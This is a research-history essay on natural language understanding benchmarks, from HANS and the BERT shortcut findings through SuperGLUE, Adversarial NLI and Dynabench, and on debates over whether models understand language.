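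The HANS paper, published in February 2019, tested the smaller version of BERT. The systems that passed the human score used larger networks and, in RoBERTa's case, far more pretraining. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) tested several of these networks and fine-tuned them for longer. It also used PAWS, a set of Quora questions with swapped words, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

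| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS (Quora) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller, earlier results | 84.0 | 53.8 | 33.5 |
| BERT, smaller, longer fine-tuning | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT, larger | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) got 80% to 82% on HANS with the larger RoBERTa, above the online workers' average but well below the linguists'. There was hardly any progress on PAWS. Tu and colleagues traced the gains on HANS to a few hundred MNLI examples that break the overlap rule. When they removed such examples from the training data, most of the models fell back to near chance on HANS, while removing the same number at random did not cause this drop. Better pretraining had apparently helped the models learn from rare exceptions, but it had not made them resistant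 to shortcuts in general.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on one simple kind of subject-object swap ranged from 0% to 66%. An MNLI score is therefore very weak evidence of whether a particular model relies on word overlap.

HANS results can also be given too much weight. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports how fine-tuned models did on two sets of items in which the words overlap but the conclusion does not follow. The models got 56.2% of the HANS items right and 93.6% of those taken from MNLI itself. HANS uses passives and words like "probably" in ways that are rare in MNLI, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar. So a model that fails HANS would not necessarily lose many points on MNLI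 without the shortcut.

Newer studies still find the problem. *UNMASK* (2026) retested the smaller BERT and found that it scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS items where word overlap gives the wrong answer. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) tested LLaMA and Qwen models on HANS after fine-tuning them on a small part of MNLI, and reported gains mostly on items where the shortcuts fail. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that large language models' success on inferences involving metaphors depended more on features such as word overlap and sentence length than on the metaphors.

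Models trained on much of the web may also have seen GLUE's items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore made new ones from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known clues. When they removed the nouns, all eight large language models they tested kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the others. When they instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not", the seven models they tested this way kept more of their accuracy on the other items. Memorisation cannot explain this pattern on new items, so current models can evidently use the same clues as BERT. There were only 168 new items in one style and 148 in the other, and most had a label from only one volunteer.

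### From shortcuts to "no understanding"

The harshest criticism of BERT was based on a test outside GLUE. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, used a task in which the model is given a claim, a reason, and two statements, and must pick the statement that links the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

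BERT's best run scored 77%, just below the 80% scored by people without training. But the word "not" was a clue to the right answer in many items. It appeared in only one of the two statements in 64% of items, and choosing that statement was right 61% of the time. BERT still reached 71% when it saw only the two statements, without the argument. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim reversed, so that the other statement became the right one and "not" no longer helped. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its median fell from 71% to 50%, which is chance. They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

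That seems fair for this dataset. But it had only 1,210 training examples, and using the clues was an easier way to lower the error than learning how arguments work. The result shows what BERT learned from those examples, but not what it could have learned from better ones or what it already knew about English.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) looked more broadly at what pretraining contributes in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They pretrained the smaller RoBERTa on text with the words in each sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned it on normal text. On average, it scored only 3.3 points lower than a model pretrained on the original text. On MNLI, it scored 82.6, compared with 86.1. A model pretrained on random words, drawn according to how common they are, did 18 points worse. So most of the benefit came from learning which words occur together in a sentence.

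Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because the tasks are too easy, or because people themselves depend less on word order than linguists have assumed. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled models still held some information about the original order. They also found that many tasks outside GLUE require knowledge of word order, often more than a model can learn in fine-tuning. Their findings suggest that the earlier result reflects a weakness of GLUE more than a fact about language.

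Bowman told Quanta Magazine that no single trick would solve all of GLUE, but that there were "lots of shortcuts" BERT could find. He also thought that the model had "really learned something substantial about language", while "definitely not understanding English in a comprehensive and robust way". The HANS results for RoBERTa fit this view well, because a model that relied only on word overlap would have stayed at 50%.

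Two years later, in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) worried that criticism had gone too far. He complained that researchers kept citing the failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. He looked at ten recent papers analysing pretrained models, and none had studied one released after the summer of 2019. On one set of pronoun puzzles, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model from Microsoft, got 96%. Bowman also thought that exaggerating the weaknesses of AI could backfire, because a company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, even when they are right about the harm it does.

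Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, a claim that no test score could settle. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it, but points out that it does not help predict how well a system will do on text-only tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related argument in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021). A model can work out which vehicle was slower when a sports car passes a mail truck, she writes, just because "sports car" often occurs near "fast". In her view, understanding the sentence requires knowing about objects and drivers, which a machine cannot learn from text alone. This shortcut is real, but the GLUE experiments do not show whether a model could ever learn to understand language from text alone.

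The newest results count against the critics' claim that models can only use shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models on new items without the usual clues, and with no words removed, the models got between 93% and 98% right. These items were easier than MNLI's and may contain clues that nobody has noticed, but the same models that benefit from MNLI's shortcuts can evidently do well without the best-known ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score "neither confirms nor refutes understanding", and they regard understanding as a matter of degree. The evidence supports Bowman's description of the 2019 systems better than Niven and Kao's: the systems had learned a fair amount about English, but often got high marks without using it.

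## SuperGLUE and the search for tests that last, 2019 to 2026

GLUE's makers published a preprint of its replacement, SuperGLUE, in May 2019, when the best model was about three points below the human score on GLUE. Microsoft passed that score in June. Wang and colleagues did not expect a machine with robust, human-level understanding of language any time soon, so they took the small gap as a sign that GLUE had become too easy. They wanted more tasks like WNLI, which was easy for people but hard for BERT.

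### Choosing tasks that BERT found hard

The team invited other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 proposals. They turned down tasks with restrictive licences or complicated formats, and tasks that required specialist knowledge, such as reading medical notes. They fine-tuned BERT on the remaining tasks and compared its scores with those of people, mostly crowdworkers they hired. Then they dropped the tasks that people needed long training to do and those on which BERT scored too close to people. On a set of ambiguous pronouns from Wikipedia, people scored 94.9 and BERT 91.0, a gap the team considered too small.

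One of the rejected tasks was PAWS, the swapped-word test on which BERT did badly after training on ordinary Quora questions. But on a version made from Wikipedia text, Wang and colleagues found that BERT scored 91.9% and their crowdworkers 84%. BERT probably did better this time because it had trained on examples of the same kind. A benchmark that comes with training data for every task can therefore miss a weakness that appears when the test differs from that data.

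The final version of SuperGLUE has eight tasks. RTE came from GLUE unchanged, and the Winograd pronoun puzzles returned in a new format as WSC. In WNLI, GLUE's version of the puzzles, sentences from the training data often reappeared in the development data with the opposite label, so a system that memorised them could do far worse than chance. Wang and colleagues removed this overlap. The other six tasks were not in GLUE, and some use whole paragraphs instead of single sentences. In COPA, one of the six, a system reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must choose whether the more likely cause is that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut.

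For tasks with two metrics, the table shows their average. The last two columns come from *DeBERTa* (2020), which describes the Microsoft system that later passed the human score.

| Task | What the system must decide | People | BERT baseline | RoBERTa | DeBERTa ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Whether the answer to a question about a passage is yes or no | 89.0 | 79.0 | 87.1 | 90.4 |
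| CB | Whether the writer of a text is committed to the truth of a clause in it | 97.35 | 87.55 | 92.85 | 96.65 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect | 100 | 73.8 | 90.6 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC | Which of several answers to a question about a paragraph are right | 66.85 | 47.05 | 68.45 | 75.95 |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills a gap in a sentence about a news article | 91.5 | 71.65 | 90.3 | 94.3 |
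| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 93.6 | 79.0 | 88.2 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 80.0 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 77.5 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 100 | 64.3 | 89.0 | 95.9 |
| SuperGLUE score | | 89.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 90.3 |

When SuperGLUE launched, people scored 89.8 and a BERT model with some extra training on related datasets scored 71.5, a gap of 18.3 points. The gap was partly due to how the team chose the tasks, since they had kept the ones on which BERT trailed people most clearly.

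SuperGLUE also had stricter rules. Developers could submit at most two sets of answers a day and six a month, which made it harder to tune a system to the hidden labels. They had to name the datasets they used, and their systems could not share information between test items, which ruled out the ranking method that had raised scores on QNLI.

### Passing the human score again

RoBERTa reached 84.6 within three months, according to *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021). In October 2019, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reported 88.9 for Google's T5, an 11-billion-parameter network that answers every task in text. In about five months, systems had closed 17.4 points of the 18.3-point gap to the human score.

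Gaining the last point needed to pass the human score took another 14 months. On 29 December 2020, a larger version of Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 89.9 as a single model, and by 6 January 2021 an ensemble had reached 90.3. Google's "T5 + Meena" also passed the human score, with 90.2. DeBERTa had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than T5. It represents each word with one vector for its content and another for its position, and uses both to work out how strongly two words are related. For instance, "deep" and "learning" are more closely related when they are side by side than when they are in different sentences.

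People still did better than DeBERTa on five of the eight tasks, and its lead came mostly from MultiRC. Without MultiRC, people would have averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa 92.3. In a 2020 talk, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman gives an example from this task. In a story, a girl's sick friend cannot come to her birthday party but then turns up. The question is whether the friend recovered, and three of the five possible answers are right. Half of the MultiRC score depends on marking every answer to a question correctly, and people managed that for only 51.9% of questions.

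The human score was also too imprecise to settle such a close comparison. For BoolQ, CB and COPA, Wang and colleagues took a majority vote of five crowdworkers on only 100 items per task. The 95% margin of error on BoolQ is about six points either way, or 0.8 points on the SuperGLUE score, more than DeBERTa's lead of 0.5. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that the human score of 80 on WiC is an average of individual scores. A majority vote would probably have given a higher score.

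*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) ranks people above DeBERTa again, by 88.7 to 87.6, using the geometric mean, which penalises a very low score on any one task. But the calculation includes two diagnostic sets that do not count towards the SuperGLUE score. On the eight scored tasks alone, the geometric mean is 89.1 for people and 89.9 for DeBERTa, so the change in ranking comes from the diagnostic sets and not from the kind of average.

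Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI" but wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at a human level of language understanding. Its main reason was that people can do a new task with few or no examples. Models' scores with few examples support this. In *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024), the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE with one example per task and no fine-tuning. OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples. The crowdworkers had practised on at most 30 examples and scored 18 points higher than GPT-3.

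Bowman told VentureBeat that there was "no reason to believe" SuperGLUE could detect much further progress, and that no successor was coming soon. In his 2020 talk, he had already doubted that anyone could build another benchmark of this kind in the near future, and wondered whether researchers' ability to build models was improving faster than their ability to build hard tests. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, also suggested that SuperGLUE might need replacing.

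### Removing the easy items

Some researchers had already begun to use the models themselves to make tests harder. In adversarial filtering, a model helps to pick out the easy items in a dataset, and the researchers throw those items away. A common version of the method, AFLite, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model, called the adversary, on part of the data, and use it to turn every other item into a vector.
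2. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on the vectors in one part and have it predict the labels in the other.
3. For each item, calculate the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Remove the items whose share is above a set threshold, and repeat until a round removes very few.

An item counts as easy for a model, called the adversary, if simple classifiers can usually predict the item's label from that model's vectors. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, removed the easy items using 18 different adversaries. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI's development data. When the strongest version of DeBERTa was the adversary, none of them got more than 45% of the remaining items right.

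### Writing items that fool a model

For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write new items, since filtering can only select from existing ones. A crowdworker saw a short passage and a label, such as "definitely correct", and had to write a sentence that fitted the label but that the model would get wrong. The worker saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model made a mistake, two other people checked the item, and a third settled any disagreement.

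In one passage, a goose ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote, "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." The sentence follows from the passage, but the model's answer was that it might or might not be true.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new items and started again. Workers tried to fool BERT in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the second and third. This became harder each time the model improved. In the first round, 18.3% of their attempts produced a confirmed mistake, compared with 8.1% in the second. The rate rose slightly to 8.6% in the third round, which added news, fiction and other kinds of text, but it fell to 6.9% on Wikipedia passages.

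The test items came only from confirmed mistakes. The table gives the accuracy of three models after training on all three rounds and several older datasets. Guessing would score 33.3%.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

The new items still allowed shortcuts. A RoBERTa model that saw only the workers' sentences, without the passages, scored 46.3% in the second round and 42.8% in the third, almost as well as one that saw both. Nie and colleagues took this to mean that the items were too hard for the models of the time. It also means that clues in the workers' sentences could account for most of RoBERTa's score above chance.

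Nie and colleagues hoped that this method would give researchers a moving target. If models caught up, people could always write another round.

### Dynabench

Dynabench, a website run by Facebook with several universities, turned this into a permanent process. The paper *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Anyone could use the site to try to fool a current model and see its answer immediately. The natural language inference task began with the three rounds of Adversarial NLI and added a fourth, in which people tried to fool two kinds of model.

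Kiela and colleagues reported that confirmed model mistakes made up 33% to 44% of the examples, depending on the task, and concluded that language processing was "far from solved". People were trying to cause mistakes, so these rates do not show how often a model fails in ordinary use. The 33.2% rate for natural language inference is also hard to reconcile with the 9.5% that Nie and colleagues gave for their three rounds, which seem to supply nearly all of the same examples. The two teams may have counted attempts differently.

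Progress was easier to see in hate speech detection. Over four rounds, trained analysts wrote examples meant to mislead a model, and developers retrained it after each round. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

### Different without being better

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Samuel Bowman and George Dahl, a researcher at Google, argued against fixing benchmarks by collecting items that current models fail. They wrote that this method is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. It can leave out skills that a task requires but that those models already have. It can also reward a new model for making different mistakes from those models instead of fewer.

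For example, suppose the adversary gets 10% of all items wrong, and the test keeps only those. A new model that also gets 10% of all items wrong, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the adversary's, will score 90% on this test. Another new model that gets only 8% of all items wrong, all of them items the adversary also missed, will score 20%, even though it makes fewer mistakes overall.

Results from Phang, Bowman and colleagues suggest that this is a real problem. When they filtered a dataset with a model and then tested a version of the same model on what was left, it usually fell several places in the ranking. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of adversary, the model used for filtering. Some of this was probably noise on MNLI, where strong adversaries left all the models with scores between about 35% and 45%, close enough for a few answers to change the order.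 Adversarial NLI shows signs of the same bias. RoBERTa beat XLNet by 6.2 points in the first round, when BERT was the adversary, but lost to it by 3.9 points in the third, when RoBERTa was the adversary.

Strong adversaries also tended to leave items on which the original annotators had disagreed. Some of those may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabeled. This problem is more serious for filtering than for Adversarial NLI, where other people had checked the test items. When Nie and colleagues had an expert examine 500 development items from each round, only 3% to 4% were ambiguous or had a debatable label.

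Kiela and colleagues accepted many of the objections. They agreed that people who are trying to fool a model may write unnatural sentences, and suggested mixing in ordinary data. They also proposed using several kinds of model as adversaries, and testing new models on every earlier round as well as on good fixed datasets. They replied "Obviously, we can't" when asked how a test could be fair to models that do not exist yet. They were more confident about comparing results over time, because machine translation researchers already use new test sets every year. An Adversarial NLI item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.64 for MNLI, but Kiela and colleagues thought it could still be a bargain if the tests lasted longer.

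These answers deal with much of the bias against one model, but they also bring Dynabench closer to what Bowman and Dahl preferred, which was to keep ordinary test sets and make them larger and harder, with more reliable labels. Their approach would also be expensive. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many test items. They estimated that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million.

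The Dynabench team did follow some of its own advice. *Dynaboard* (2021) describes a service that scored models on all three rounds of Adversarial NLI, MNLI and an older dataset, and could also run them on HANS. By April 2022, when *Dynatask* (2022) appeared, groups from Oxford, Sheffield and the Alan Turing Institute had their own tasks on the site. There is little sign of major activity after that, and Dynabench did not replace fixed benchmarks as the usual way to compare models.

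### Whether harder tests lasted longer

A system first passed the human score on SuperGLUE after about 20 months, compared with 14 for GLUE, but most of the progress came early. The two benchmarks started with similar gaps, of 17.1 points for GLUE if the best baseline was 70.0, and 18.3 for SuperGLUE. Systems took 13 months to close 81% of the GLUE gap, but only about five to close 95% of the SuperGLUE gap. For most of SuperGLUE's 20 months, the best system was less than a point below the human score, and researchers could no longer learn much from the benchmark about which systems were better.

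Systems also passed the human score quickly on other reading tests. According to the AI Index, they took 25 months to do so on the first version of SQuAD, by a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. They took ten months on the second version, which added questions with no answer in the passage. By contrast, Nie and colleagues put the time at about 15 years for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

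In its first year and a half, Adversarial NLI remained harder for models than SuperGLUE. In April 2021, Kiela and colleagues reported that the best models still scored no more than 50% on the second and third rounds, and that GPT-3 was barely above chance. This suggests that writing items against a model can keep a test difficult for longer, although the items are hard partly because the test leaves out everything that model got right.

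By January 2021 the best GLUE score was 90.8, and Bowman and Dahl wrote that systems had approached or passed the human score on all nine tasks. Researchers have since used GLUE and SuperGLUE for other purposes. In 2024 they used SuperGLUE to study how well DeBERTa learns from a few examples, where scores still had plenty of room to improve. In 2026, *UNMASK* and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used MNLI to study shortcuts, for which the dataset's well-known flaws are an advantage.

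Newer tests ask much harder questions. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues introduced a test of reasoning across many disciplines in *Humanity's Last Exam* and reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the same test. The newer model could use tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. After 22 months, the test still leaves more room for improvement than SuperGLUE did after five months, but systems have already gained 66 points on it.
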